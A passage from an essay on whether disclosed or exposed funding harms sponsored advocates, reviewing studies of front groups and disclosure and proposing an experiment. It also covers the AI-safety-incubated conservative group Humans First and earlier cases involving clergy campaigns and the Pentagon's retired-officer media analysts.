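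The Institute for Justice, which challenges disclosure laws in court, paid for the survey, and Primo presented the results as an expert witness, as he states on the first page. His argument is still persuasive for well-publicised campaigns, but it hardly applies to a retired officer who privately takes a grant. Nobody could guess that sponsor from a rally or a voter guide, so disclosure would tell the audience something new.

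### A distrusted funder behind a respectable name

Of the studies that revealed a funder, the one with the best sample is about tobacco. In 2017 Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which calls itself independent, and pledged it about $1 billion over 12 years. For *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, Legg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,580 British adults in October 2020, then removed those who had no opinion on some questions, which left 1,337. Each participant read a description of the tobacco company, the Foundation or the charity Cancer Research UK, taken from the organisation's own website.

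On a 7-point scale, average trust was 5.79 for the cancer charity, 5.04 for the Foundation and 4.66 for the company. When the researchers told the Foundation's 431 readers where its money came from, their average trust fell to 4.77. Giving the company's research an independent name had raised trust by 0.38 points, and disclosing the funding removed 0.27 of them. The remaining difference of 0.11 points was too small to mean much.

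After the revelation, readers' belief in the honesty and good intentions of the Foundation's scientists fell from 5.06 to 4.71, while their rating of the scientists' competence barely changed, from 4.86 to 4.93. In Wood's terms, readers suspected a reporting bias rather than ignorance. If people reacted the same way to a sponsored colonel, they would still be confident that the colonel understands weapons, but less confident that they were hearing everything the colonel knows.

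Legg and colleagues also found that people with more conservative views lost less trust in the Foundation. This may be because many conservatives favour business and light regulation, which a tobacco company stands for. They might react more strongly to money from effective altruists, so the finding may not apply to sponsors in general.

Like the front-group study, the experiment had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without learning about the money. People who hear a damaging fact and are immediately asked the same questions again may feel they are supposed to change their answers. The total fall, about a fifth of a standard deviation, may therefore be an overestimate.

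### How long a warning lasts

Campaigners who expect a front group to appear can try what psychologists call inoculation. They warn people that someone will try to change their minds, then rebut a weak form of the argument in the hope that people will resist the stronger form later.

The warning in the front-group experiment was general. It was headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead" and did not mention wetlands, drug prices or litter. It was attributed to Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, a group the researchers had made up. After the press release, support for government action was 5.45 among warned students and 5.13 among unwarned students. Pfau and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 1% level, but the test statistic they give corresponds to about 5.4%, just above the usual 5% limit. The difference after the hidden backing was revealed, 5.70 against 5.27,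 is better supported. The warning did not significantly change students' opinions of the front groups.

A much larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people fake pro-Russian comments on three issues. The comments changed people's opinions and made them less certain, even when the researchers had warned them. Of the three kinds of warning, only the one that rebutted the arguments in the comments protected people, and only briefly. The researchers recommended repeated warnings about particular issues instead of one general lesson in media literacy.

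The two experiments may not conflict, because they differ in many ways. One used press releases from organisations, while the other used comments from apparently ordinary people, which gave readers no group name to be suspicious of. But the larger study suggests that relying on a single general warning would be unwise, and neither experiment shows whether warnings also make people suspicious of honest groups. The experiment with ChatGPT suggests that they might, since a message about bias weakened the chatbot's corrections. An opponent who calls AI safety advocacy astroturfing could weaken the messages of unpaid speakers in the same way.

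### Whether honest groups pay for it

No experiment described here exposed one front group and then measured trust in an honest group with a similar name. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*. They invented a park rangers' organisation called Get Outdoors, choosing rangers because Americans trust them and see them as neither left-wing nor right-wing. Some participants read that the organisation had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 election, some that it had endorsed Donald Trump, and the rest read nothing about an endorsement.

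Both endorsements reduced trust in Get Outdoors and people's willingness to defer to its expertise. They also affected opinions of park rangers in general, although the profession had not endorsed anyone. The endorsements accounted for 29% to 34% of the variation in attitudes towards the organisation and 6% to 13% of the variation in attitudes towards the profession. The weakest result was the Biden endorsement's effect on trust in rangers generally, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

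Participants were less likely to support Get Outdoors when it had endorsed a presidential candidate, even the one they supported. Clark and colleagues asked them to vote on which of three groups should get a $100 donation. Among Trump supporters, 72.5% chose Get Outdoors when it had endorsed nobody and 54.1% when it had endorsed Trump. Among Biden supporters, the share fell from 63.5% to 52.3% when it had endorsed Biden. A retired officer who speaks for a veterans' group about AI might therefore lose some standing with conservatives by becoming visibly partisan, even on their side.

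In other experiments, the researchers tried to repair trust by telling people that an organisation, such as one of professors or police officers, would take steps to keep its members' politics out of its work. This mostly failed to change people's views of how political the organisation was. A sponsored speaker's assurances of independence may do no better.

The experiment tested an open endorsement, though, rather than hidden money. The rangers were also fictional, so participants had no history with Get Outdoors to weigh against that one fact, whereas real veterans and clergy have reputations that took much longer to form. The experiment makes spillover plausible but doesn't show how large it would be after a funding scandal.

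Lock and Seele found weaker evidence pointing the same way. Students who thought such lobbying was more common trusted the organisation in the story less, whether it had used fake citizens or an open alliance. Perceived frequency explained about 10% of the variation in trust. However, the researchers did not randomly vary this perception. Some students may have been more suspicious in general, which led them both to distrust the organisation and to assume such lobbying was common.

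### Why the results differ

In the experiments with the largest effects, participants learned about deception as well as funding. Students read that a group called Keep America Beautiful was working against rules on litter, or that supposed citizens had invented their names. In the tobacco survey, people learned only who paid, and trust fell by about as much as the independent name had raised it. They ended up treating the Foundation much like its sponsor, but no worse. If that holds elsewhere, a speaker whose funding is revealed would probably lose the benefit of seeming independent, and one who lied about it would probably end up less trusted than the sponsor would have been if it had spoken openly.

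Prominence could explain much of the same pattern. Students in the front-group research read more than 400 words about the hidden sponsor and its purpose, while visitors to the climate websites saw only a name and viewers of the Californian advertisements saw a few seconds of small print. The studies that revealed deception did so at length, so it is impossible to tell from them how much damage came from the deception and how much came from readers giving the disclosure their full attention.

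Trust also depends on who the sponsor is, and not only on the sponsor's reputation. According to Michigan State University's *Public skeptical of research if tied to a company* (2017), many people distrust health research that has an industry partner, even one with a good reputation. Viewers of the Californian advertisements didn't object to the Sierra Club in this way. A company that helps study the risks of its own products has an obvious reason to want a particular answer. An environmental group that pays for an environmental advertisement also has a motive, but one that its supporters share.

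AI safety funders don't fit neatly into either group. Most of the public has probably never heard of Coefficient Giving, so people might not notice a line naming it, just as they didn't notice the name on the climate website. The name would mean more to them once an opponent had explained that a Facebook billionaire and effective altruism were behind it. When an audience doesn't recognise the sponsor's name, disclosing it delays the reaction and leaves someone else to describe the sponsor.

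The studies also measured two outcomes, trust in a speaker and belief in the speaker's argument, and belief seems to be more durable. People doubted the astroturf climate sites but still moved towards their position. Unwarned students kept most of the change in opinion that the press release had caused, even after they turned against the group that wrote it. The public might therefore go on worrying about AI after a sponsored pastor had been discredited. That could reassure an advocate, but it would reassure the pastor less, since the pastor would still have to face the congregation.

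### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment appears to have tested a conservative, an officer or a cleric backed by AI safety funders. Studies of oil and tobacco companies are a poor substitute because safety funders mostly don't stand to profit from the policies they support, and because the speakers in those studies were organisations rather than people with a rank or a church. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland tested climate messages from more comparable speakers, but gave those speakers no sponsors.

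The missing test should randomly assign members of the audience that advocates want to reach, such as Republican voters, to five groups.

| Group | What participants read first | What they read next |
|---|---|---|
| No message | An article that has nothing to do with AI | An unrelated news story |
| Researcher | A warning about AI from a safety researcher | An unrelated news story |
| Unexpected messenger | The same warning from a retired officer | An unrelated news story |
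| Backing disclosed | The same warning, which the officer opens by naming the sponsor and the sum | An unrelated news story |
| Backing exposed | The officer's warning without any mention of the sponsor | A news story that reveals the sponsor, the sum and the officer's silence |

Comparing the officer with the researcher would show whether an unexpected messenger is worth finding. Comparing the officer who discloses with the one whose sponsor stays hidden would show how much less effective disclosure makes the officer. For a funder, the most important comparison is between the officer who discloses and the researcher. If the officer is still more effective, sponsors can support such speakers openly and still benefit. If not, the approach depends on the audience not knowing about the money.

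The results would also show when hiding the sponsor stops being the better choice, even for someone who cares only about persuasion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officer raises concern about AI by 0.20 standard deviations when the sponsor stays hidden and by 0.15 when it is disclosed, but lowers concern by 0.05 when a hidden sponsor is exposed. If *p* is the chance of exposure, hiding the sponsor raises concern by 0.20 − 0.25*p* on average, which is more than 0.15 only when *p* is below 20%. This calculation leaves out any harm to other officers and the fact that hiding the money deceives the audience whether or not anyone finds out.

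A sensible experiment would look for differences of about 0.15 standard deviations, since the fall in trust in the tobacco survey was only slightly larger. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it is real. A common rule of thumb, 16 divided by the square of the difference, gives about 711 people per group, or 3,555 across five groups. The exact formula gives 698 per group. Correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm across four main comparisons raises this to about 990 per group.

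Smaller differences take many more people to detect. If disclosure halved a speaker's 0.15 advantage over the researcher, detecting the remaining 0.075 would take about 2,844 people per group. Advocates who want separate results for officers, pastors and politicians would also need three groups for each kind of speaker, plus two that all three could share. That makes 11 groups, or 7,821 people at the original size of 711 per group.

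The news story should report the same sponsor and sum as the officer's own disclosure, or the experiment will mix the effect of concealment with the effect of extra information, as the earlier studies did. Five groups also aren't enough to separate the effect of who reveals the money from the effect of when the audience learns of it. A sixth group, in which the officer volunteers the fact after the warning, would fix that. A seventh could hear from a researcher who discloses the same grant, since safety researchers often have the same funders and it would be unfair to hide theirs.

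Researchers should question participants again some weeks later, because the fake-comment experiment shows how quickly a reaction can fade. They should also ask about a second officer who has taken no money, to measure spillover directly. If they use a real speaker with a real grant, everything participants read about the backing can be true.

The basic version would cost about $36,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per participant. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend nearly three times that on content creators every month.

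## Humans First, a conservative group started by AI safety staff

Humans First is the closest thing to that experiment outside a laboratory. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety set up the group, a well-known Trump loyalist came to lead it, and opponents publicised its connection to the center almost as soon as it launched. Nobody assigned audiences at random or measured what they believed, so we can't use the case to estimate how much exposure harms a messenger. But what people did after the connection became public is fairly well documented, and it doesn't fit the simple prediction that exposure ruins a messenger.

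### Who started it

Joe Allen worked as a concert rigger before he became a technology writer and then an editor on Bannon's programme, War Room. His main worry was transhumanism, which he thinks should trouble Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. According to Transformer, he was summing up his views as "Humans First" by May 2025. That year he met Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, and Oliver Zhang, its managing director. He says they began discussing a new group in the summer.

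Allen did not share their fear that AI would lead to collective ruin. He told a reporter he thought the warnings were perhaps exaggerated but compelling enough to build a social movement on. This counts in favour of his independence, since a hired spokesman would be unlikely to say that his sponsor may be exaggerating.

In January 2026, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked on special projects at the Center, incorporated the group in California. NBC News reported that the Center had "incubated" the group and given it a loan, which it would repay once it had raised donations from individuals. According to The Dossier, the two men incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later.

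Center staff were also looking for someone to run the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser suggested Amy Kremer. She had met Allen in December. Tom Gaitens, an adviser to the group, also helped recruit her. Kremer had organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009, chaired the group behind the Tea Party Express bus tours and founded Women for Trump. She helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

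Steinhauser told Transformer that he valued Kremer's ability to inspire people to act and to deliver a message. He did not mention any record on AI. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. She may be entirely sincere, but her public warnings seem to date from after her recruitment, whereas Allen had been warning about AI before the Center's staff approached anyone about a group. His word is therefore better evidence about AI than hers.

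Press accounts disagree about who founded the group. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) calls Kremer a co-founder, Steidler's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* calls her the founder, and The Dossier calls Allen a co-founder. The incorporation records are better evidence, and they point to the Center's employees. Allen supplied the slogan and some of the idea, and Kremer joined after others had created the organisation. She told the Washington Examiner that it had been spun out of the Center by the time she arrived. That may be true legally, but Center staff had been asking around for someone to do her job.

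### A month in public as a nonpartisan group

Humans First launched in March 2026 with two "coalitions", a conservative one under Kremer and a progressive one under the organiser Alexander McCoy. It held nine town halls in the first weeks of the month, four of them in Florida, according to Spitfire News, an independent news site. The group backed Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. The state senate had passed the bill, but the house speaker, Daniel Perez, said the house would not vote on it. Kremer led a group to his office to demand a vote.

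The Manhattan town hall, in a church on the Upper West Side, drew more than 50 people, most of them apparently liberal. All three speakers from Humans First had a background in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies. The list included Anthropic, the AI company most associated with effective altruism, which counts against the idea that the group was a vehicle for Anthropic.

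When the Spitfire News reporter asked about money, an organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and that it had since become independent. So the organisers did not lie about its origins, at least on that occasion. But the group advertised itself as a "nonpartisan social movement" of everyday people, and The Dossier says its website did not name its founders. Most visitors would have assumed that the founders were among those everyday people. Of the six things to ask about a campaign, the group did badly on who founded it and how much it disclosed about its founders without being asked. It did better on whether its supporters were real, since the people in the church had come with their own worries about jobs, schools and chatbots used as therapists.

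### Schachtel's article

In March, Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, called Humans First a censorship vehicle that the "Effective Altruist left" had built and disguised for conservatives. As evidence, he cited that Zhang and Agarwal had incorporated the group, that both worked at the Center, and that the Center had received money from Dustin Moskovitz. He also said that the group's Instagram account had consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism.

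Schachtel was right about who incorporated the group and the Center's main source of money. He gives much less support for the claim about censorship, which rests on his view of what safety advocates mean by "harmful" content. The May letter, the group's most prominent demand, is about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure and does not mention speech. Schachtel also has a side in the debate. Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council promotes President Trump's plan to speed up AI development.

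The article spread widely for a newsletter post. David Sacks and Elon Musk both promoted it on X when it appeared, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. In July the investor Marc Andreessen amplified a thread that cited it and alleged that Humans First was really a socialist group. The New Republic called the facts "coalition-building, not deceit", because a few effective altruists had fostered a group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to conservatives. That reasonably describes what happened after April, but it is too kind to the first two months, when the public could not easily find out who was fostering the group.

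Reports also differ on how much Coefficient Giving granted to the Center. The Dossier puts the total at more than $12 million, while Transformer puts it at $10.5 million up to early 2024. Both could be right if Coefficient made more grants after that. It is unclear from either figure how much of the money reached Humans First.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center anything for several years, and that Humans First had never taken his money. She told the Washington Examiner that she didn't know who he was. But the grants in Transformer's total continued until about two years before Humans First was incorporated, so "several years" overstates the gap. A loan from an organisation that Moskovitz had helped fund is also indirect support from him.

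In August, Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan from the Center and would step up its fundraising over the next several months to do so. Her account is probably reliable, since she had no reason to invent a debt to the Center. She declined to say how large the loan was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders, although by then it had hired six new advisers and staff. The debt doesn't necessarily give the Center control over the group, but the group can't say it has cut its ties to the Center while the debt is outstanding.

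The Center did not respond to Transformer either. Its policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, speaking in a personal capacity, said that Humans First fit the Center's mission and that both wanted ordinary Americans, not an elite, to make decisions about AI. The Center had earlier told NBC News that it wanted effective altruism to have less influence on AI safety. That answers the accusation about ideology, but not the one about who set up a grassroots movement.

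### Why it became conservative

In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an America First AI policy. Kremer became its chair. The progressives were to form their own organisation, but by August McCoy had left and neither group had announced an executive director.

Transformer concluded that criticism "seems to have played a significant role" in the change. Trump listened to Sacks and Andreessen, and he has often distrusted political groups that are friendly with Democrats, so a group that hoped to persuade him had a motive to drop its left wing. Transformer quotes nobody inside the organisation saying this was the reason.

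Kremer calls the decision practical. She said the left and the right have different vocabularies and ways of working, and that conservatives would not trust a leader with formal ties to people who had wanted Kamala Harris to be president. The Manhattan evening partly supports her account, since people shared their pronouns and Bernie Sanders got a friendly mention, neither of which would have been welcome at a Tea Party rally. The plan to give the progressives their own organisation also supports it, because the founders could have shut the left half down if they had only wanted to placate the White House.

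Her explanation accounts less well for the timing. Everyone involved knew in January that American conservatives and progressives talk differently, and the founders had created two coalitions for that reason. The arrangement had been public for about a month when they abandoned it, soon after some of the best-known men in technology promoted an article calling it a fake. Most likely the practical problem was real and the criticism made it urgent. However, the version of the article on The Dossier's site already mentions a rebrand, so either Schachtel revised it later or the group had started to change its image before he first published.

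The rebrand did not answer critics' charge that the group was hiding its origins in the AI safety movement. It removed the progressives but did not change who had founded the group or who had lent it money. Schachtel said that the founders had only changed the wrapper on a product. *Fake MAGA?*, a June Daily Wire article by Berrien, cited the group's nonpartisan label as a "walk-back" from its conservative one, although the nonpartisan label came first. Because the group had described itself both ways within a few weeks, critics could use either description against the other.

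The rebrand, meant to make Humans First look more authentic to conservatives, also drove away its most credible founder, Allen, whose views on AI demonstrably came first. He considers himself politically homeless and quit over the split between left and right. (The Dossier lists him as a senior fellow, a title he must have held only briefly if Transformer's later account is correct.)

### Sixty signatures in May

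On 18 May Humans First released its letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, which demanded government approval of AI models before their release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reports that the letter compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and argued that models able to help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserve the same care. Most White House officials believed that light regulation would win the AI race, and even those who favoured testing had backed away from the idea of requiring government approval.

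Bannon told Axios that the letter took the campaign to the "next level". He had already warned about AI for more than a year and had let Allen promote the Florida tour on his programme, so his signature is weak evidence that the group had persuaded anyone, but it is good evidence that the exposure had not driven him away. The total number of signatories overstates the letter's independent support, because some of the others had ties to the campaign. Kremer chaired the organisation that ran the letter, Steinhauser led an AI safety group and had recommended Kremer for her job, and Cathy Latham, a former Georgia elector for Trump, is the group's Texas director.

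It is also hard to credit the letter with changing policy. The letter opens by thanking Trump for already considering an executive order to vet dangerous models, according to The New Republic. Transformer reports that by August the administration had become more hands-on, for instance by putting export controls on models it considered dangerous. But by then Sacks had moved to an advisory position and Sriram Krishnan, another opponent of regulation, had left. Either change could have affected policy more than the letter did.

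### From superintelligence to water bills

The group next campaigned against AI data centers, a more local issue. On 18 June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that Humans First would hold a day of protest a month later, with rallies arranged in at least 13 places in five states. The number had grown to at least 125 by the morning of the event, according to *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026). The final count was 142 protests in 42 states, including 18 in Texas.

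Many of the events were small. The group's spokesman said he was thrilled with the turnout but had no national figure. Local organisers told Reuters that attendance was lower than expected in Atlanta and some rural areas. Attendance counts exist for a few individual events.

| Protest on 18 July | People | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | A local organiser, in Reuters |
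| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30 | Transformer's reporter |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 | Steidler, a critic who attended |
| Atlanta, Georgia | About 12 | A volunteer, in Reuters |
| Tyler, Texas | About 12 | Reuters |

The five published counts of protesters average about 24. If the other protests were similar, about 3,300 people took part nationwide, but five counts that happened to be published are a poor sample, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that the protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated.

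The protesters were not particularly conservative either. Fox News' *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (2026) reported that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. WCBM's *There’s a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the ‘Conservative’ Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile Townhall article that the radio station reposted, quotes the details. The group's website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as organiser of a protest outside Chicago, and people in Gilroy, California, carried signs against the immigration agency ICE.

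Fox's criticism of the label was fair, because a group that calls itself a conservative social movement should not count Green Party rallies as proof of conservative anger. But the evidence shows local left-wing activists joining a national event, not controlling its organiser, and the network was not very hidden, since it appears on the organiser's website. Kremer herself told Reuters that the anger was nonpartisan.

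The subject had also changed. Protesters wanted open planning, protection for water supplies, well-paid union jobs and some way to hold developers to their promises. People who care about these things may have no opinion on whether a superintelligent system would obey humans. Kremer still argues that AI is a danger to humanity, and told an interviewer that it "could wipe us off the face of the planet". But a safety funder who counted all 142 protests as a return on the loan would mostly be counting people whose objection is to a construction project.

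### Kenilworth

Transformer's reporter attended one of these protests on 18 July in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where the company CoreWeave plans a data centre. Residents had been fighting such projects at borough council meetings before Humans First appeared. One of them, Renee Spaziani, decided to help organise the protest after seeing an advertisement on Facebook. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for any advertisement, only social media posts inviting local groups to sign up.

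Apart from Spaziani, the protesters who talked to the reporter seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. They were protesting against a particular building in their own town, and they kept going through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Spaziani pointed out to the crowd a woman in a wheelchair who had come with an oxygen tank. People who had never heard of Kremer cannot have been persuaded by her loyalty to Trump or put off by the Center's loan.

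Before the protest, some progressives who were thinking of coming looked up Humans First and emailed Spaziani because it seemed closely tied to conservative movements. They feared that it also stood for white nationalism, ICE and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani dismissed their concerns. She didn't know that Kremer had helped to organise the January 6 rally until a journalist told her on the day of the protest. She replied that her focus was on the data centre.

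In Kenilworth, the awkward disclosure was about Kremer, the messenger, and nobody seems to have raised the sponsor. The Center's staff had wanted someone whose loyalty Trump's supporters could not question, but the record that gave Kremer that standing also alarmed progressives. An unexpected messenger who is believable to one audience can be a liability with another, even when the funding is fully public. It isn't known whether any of the people who wrote to Spaziani stayed home.

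### What happened after the attacks

Humans First stayed active through the autumn. In September, Kremer, whom the Republican National Committee listed as one of its Georgia members, led the group's "Data Center Revolt" bus tour through key midterm states, according to Semafor's *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (2026). The bus also stopped in Lincoln, Illinois, according to Raju's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln* (2026), and in Utah. KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* pictured Kylie Kremer of Humans First beside a cardboard cutout of the developer Kevin O'Leary.

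On 16 October the group published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposed export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). The visa proposal is mild evidence that the conservatives now write their own demands, because visa restrictions are not an obvious priority for a research nonprofit in San Francisco.

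On most visible measures, the group did better after the exposure than before it. It went from nine town halls in part of a month to 142 protests in a day, and it gathered its 60 signatures two months after Schachtel's article. Kremer had failed to get the Florida speaker to hold a vote in March, but she was meeting lawmakers in Washington in late July. The press also continued to cover the group. A New York Times story that the Miami Herald carried in the spring called it conservative and mentioned in the next sentence that it had been spun out of the Center.

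The exposure may still have done harm. Public anger at data centres was rising throughout, and by June only 14% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll would support one in their community to serve the big technology firms. A group organising against data centres that summer would probably have grown whoever founded it. Without the attacks, Humans First might have grown faster, kept Allen, or repaid its loan. The attacks may have deterred donors in particular, because a conservative who gives money has more reason to check who else is funding the group than someone who joins a protest.

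Many of the loudest critics were also never going to be won over. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a French officer at the storming of the Bastille, works for the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. His contempt is weak evidence of how the Republican voters the group was meant to reach would react. Transformer found that criticism of the group's funding was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington. Most of the people Humans First wanted to reach probably never read about its funding, whereas every participant in the experiments with front groups read the exposure.

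Humans First shows that a conservative group can survive the news that AI safety staff created it. Its survival doesn't show how often such groups survive, or whether this one persuaded any conservative to fear AI more. Comparing it with Humans in Control, another grassroots group for AI safeguards, would help. Vael Gates founded that group in the same month that Humans First was incorporated, and *Announcing Humans in Control*, which appeared on LessWrong after a change of director in August, still describes it as cross-partisan. But the two groups differ in their leaders and aims as well as their politics, so even a large gap in their results would be hard to attribute to the exposure of Humans First's origins.

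Humans First may have better evidence, because it knows whom it asked to sign the May letter, who refused, and what reasons they gave. If many of Trump's allies agreed with the text but declined because of the Center, the exposure hurt recruitment after all, and the 60 public signatures don't show those refusals.

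## Clergy and retired officers whose backers became known

Critics of Humans First mostly asked whether its founders were really conservatives. Clergy and retired officers face different standards. Believers expect a cleric to answer to scripture and a congregation, so they will ask whether a donor's other causes conflict with what the cleric preaches, even if the cleric made no money from the grant. The public expects a retired officer to be nonpartisan and to have no commercial stake in the advice, so people will ask what the officer stands to gain, even if the contract is with a company nobody dislikes.

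### Hewlett's money and the Evangelical Climate Initiative

In early 2006 more than 80 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, a campaign against global warming. Its signers included the megachurch pastor Rick Warren and David Neff, the editor of Christianity Today. On 27 January the Hewlett Foundation had awarded $475,000 for the Initiative's work over the next 12 months, according to the foundation's grant record, *National Religious Partnership for the Environment* (2006). The money went to the Partnership, a religious environmental coalition, not directly to the signers.

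The organisers were open about this. According to Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition*, Jim Ball, who spoke for the Initiative, told a press conference that Hewlett, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Pew Charitable Trusts had contributed. He also said that a $500,000 grant from the Partnership was paying for the advertisements, with television spots planned in states such as Kansas and Tennessee. Most of that grant probably came from Hewlett, which had just given the Partnership nearly the same amount for the same purpose.

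Ball gained little by disclosing Hewlett's funding, because his opponents told evangelicals what else Hewlett paid for, which mattered far more to them. Hewlett also supported Planned Parenthood and other advocates of legal abortion, and Baptist Press reported that Concerned Women for America and Operation Rescue, which both oppose abortion, criticised the Initiative for using its money. The evangelical blogger Challies, in *The Funding Behind The Evangelical Climate Initiative*, credited Concerned Women for America with the research and called its discovery surprising and disturbing, although Ball had already named the foundation to reporters.

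Jay Richards of the Acton Institute, a free-market religious think tank, accepted that the signers had joined in good faith but feared that organisations with contempt for their beliefs were exploiting them. A pastor can't answer this criticism by insisting he is sincere, because Richards was questioning the pastors' judgement, which their congregations also rely on.

It is hard to say how much damage this did. Congress has never passed a national cap on carbon emissions like the one Joe Lieberman, the campaign's Senate ally, was proposing. Teles and Bean later studied why the evangelical climate campaign failed. They stress that environmentalists had pulled evangelicals into it, and that its leaders could convene people but did not build a mobilised following. If they are right, the campaign would have struggled whoever funded it. But Hewlett also funded the project their study was part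 of, so they had some reason to play down the donor's part in the failure.

### Who paid for the Evangelical Immigration Table's advertisements

The Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition that wanted Congress to reform immigration law, ran into similar trouble in 2013, but its donors are harder to trace. The National Immigration Forum, an immigration advocacy group, and Sojourners, a progressive Christian organisation, jointly announced a $250,000 campaign for the Table that included national advertisements on a Christian broadcasting network and billboards near congressional offices in four states. On 2 June Matthew Boyle of Breitbart News called the Table a front group for the billionaire George Soros, the Ford Foundation and others on the "institutional left".

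In the radio advertisements, evangelical leaders read from the Gospel of Matthew: "I was a stranger, and you welcomed me". In The Christian Post's *Bait and Switch*, an evangelical critic objected that the advertisements left out the rest of what scripture teaches about immigration and did not disclose who was funding them. For a cleric these complaints are connected, because the funding offers a possible motive for the alleged selective reading of the Bible.

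The Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, a member of the Table, replied that it had used no money from Soros. The Christian Post's *Evangelical Immigration Table Says No George Soros Money Was Used* reported the denial and disclosed that Rodriguez was one of its editorial advisers. The critic had called the Table a project of the National Immigration Forum and said that Soros funded the Forum. The accusation and the denial could both be true, because the Forum could have taken Soros's grants and paid for the advertisements out of other donations. Even then, the grants could have helped indirectly by covering expenses such as rent and freeing other money for advertising. It is clear who announced the advertisements and roughly what they cost, but not whose money paid for them.

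On 20 August the Evangelical Immigration Table (2013) announced a radio purchase of more than $400,000, its largest so far, which brought its total media spending to nearly $1 million. Local pastors were to record advertisements for 56 congressional districts in 14 states, at about $7,000 per district, according to Christianity Today's *Radio Ads Continue ‘Largest Ever’ Immigration Reform Effort by Evangelicals* (2013). Dozens of pastors were therefore still willing to take part more than two months after the accusation. They may not have believed the accusation, may not have minded, or may never have heard it.

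The Senate passed an immigration bill that June, but the House never voted on it. House Republicans had many reasons unrelated to Soros to oppose the bill, so its failure is poor evidence that the accusation worked.

### The Pentagon's television analysts

From 2002 the Pentagon cultivated retired officers who commented on war for American television and radio. David Barstow of The New York Times exposed the programme on 20 April 2008, using 8,000 pages of records that the newspaper had sued to obtain. His article won a Pulitzer Prize and is available in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by David Barstow*. Officials in the records called the analysts "message force multipliers" who would present the administration's themes "in the form of their own opinions".

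These retired officers were useful to the Pentagon because viewers thought they were independent. They were not unexpected messengers in the strict sense, since nobody is surprised when a general supports a war.

The networks paid many of the analysts $500 to $1,000 per appearance. The Pentagon did not pay them to speak, but it gave them access. On 24 June 2005 it flew about ten of them to the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay, and officials briefed them on the flights both ways and during the visit. That afternoon Donald Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN viewers by phone from the base that the impressions people were getting from the media were "totally false".

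The analysts' access to the Pentagon was also worth money. As a group, they represented more than 150 military contractors as lobbyists, executives, directors or consultants, and viewers were hardly ever told. John Garrett, a retired Marine colonel, was an unpaid analyst for Fox News and a lobbyist who helped firms win Pentagon contracts. In January 2007 he wrote to the Pentagon to ask which points it wanted him to cover and which it would "prefer to downplay". He acknowledged to Barstow that he used what he learned to find opportunities for clients.

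Some of the pressure on the analysts came from loyalty rather than from a sponsor. William Nash, a retired Army general who worked for ABC, said he found it very hard to criticise the Army because it was his life. Such loyalty can affect what an officer says even if he has no commercial interests.

Two official inquiries came to milder conclusions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a legal opinion, *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009). The Department of Defense Inspector General, the Pentagon's own watchdog, published *Review of Matters Related to the Office of the Assistant Secretary* (2011).

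| Question | Barstow's article | Official inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| How many officers took part? | More than 75 | 74, but only 7 of them attended at least half of the 147 events |
| Did they have ties to contractors? | Most did | 43 did |
| Did the Pentagon want them to keep quiet? | It told them not to quote briefers or describe their contacts | GAO found only a rule against naming individual sources |
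| Did critics lose their access? | Many analysts said that sustained criticism had a price | Four said they were dropped for criticism, and the Inspector General confirmed one case, General Barry McCaffrey |
| Did they profit from the briefings? | Some used them for marketing and networking | 34 of the 35 whom the Inspector General asked said no |

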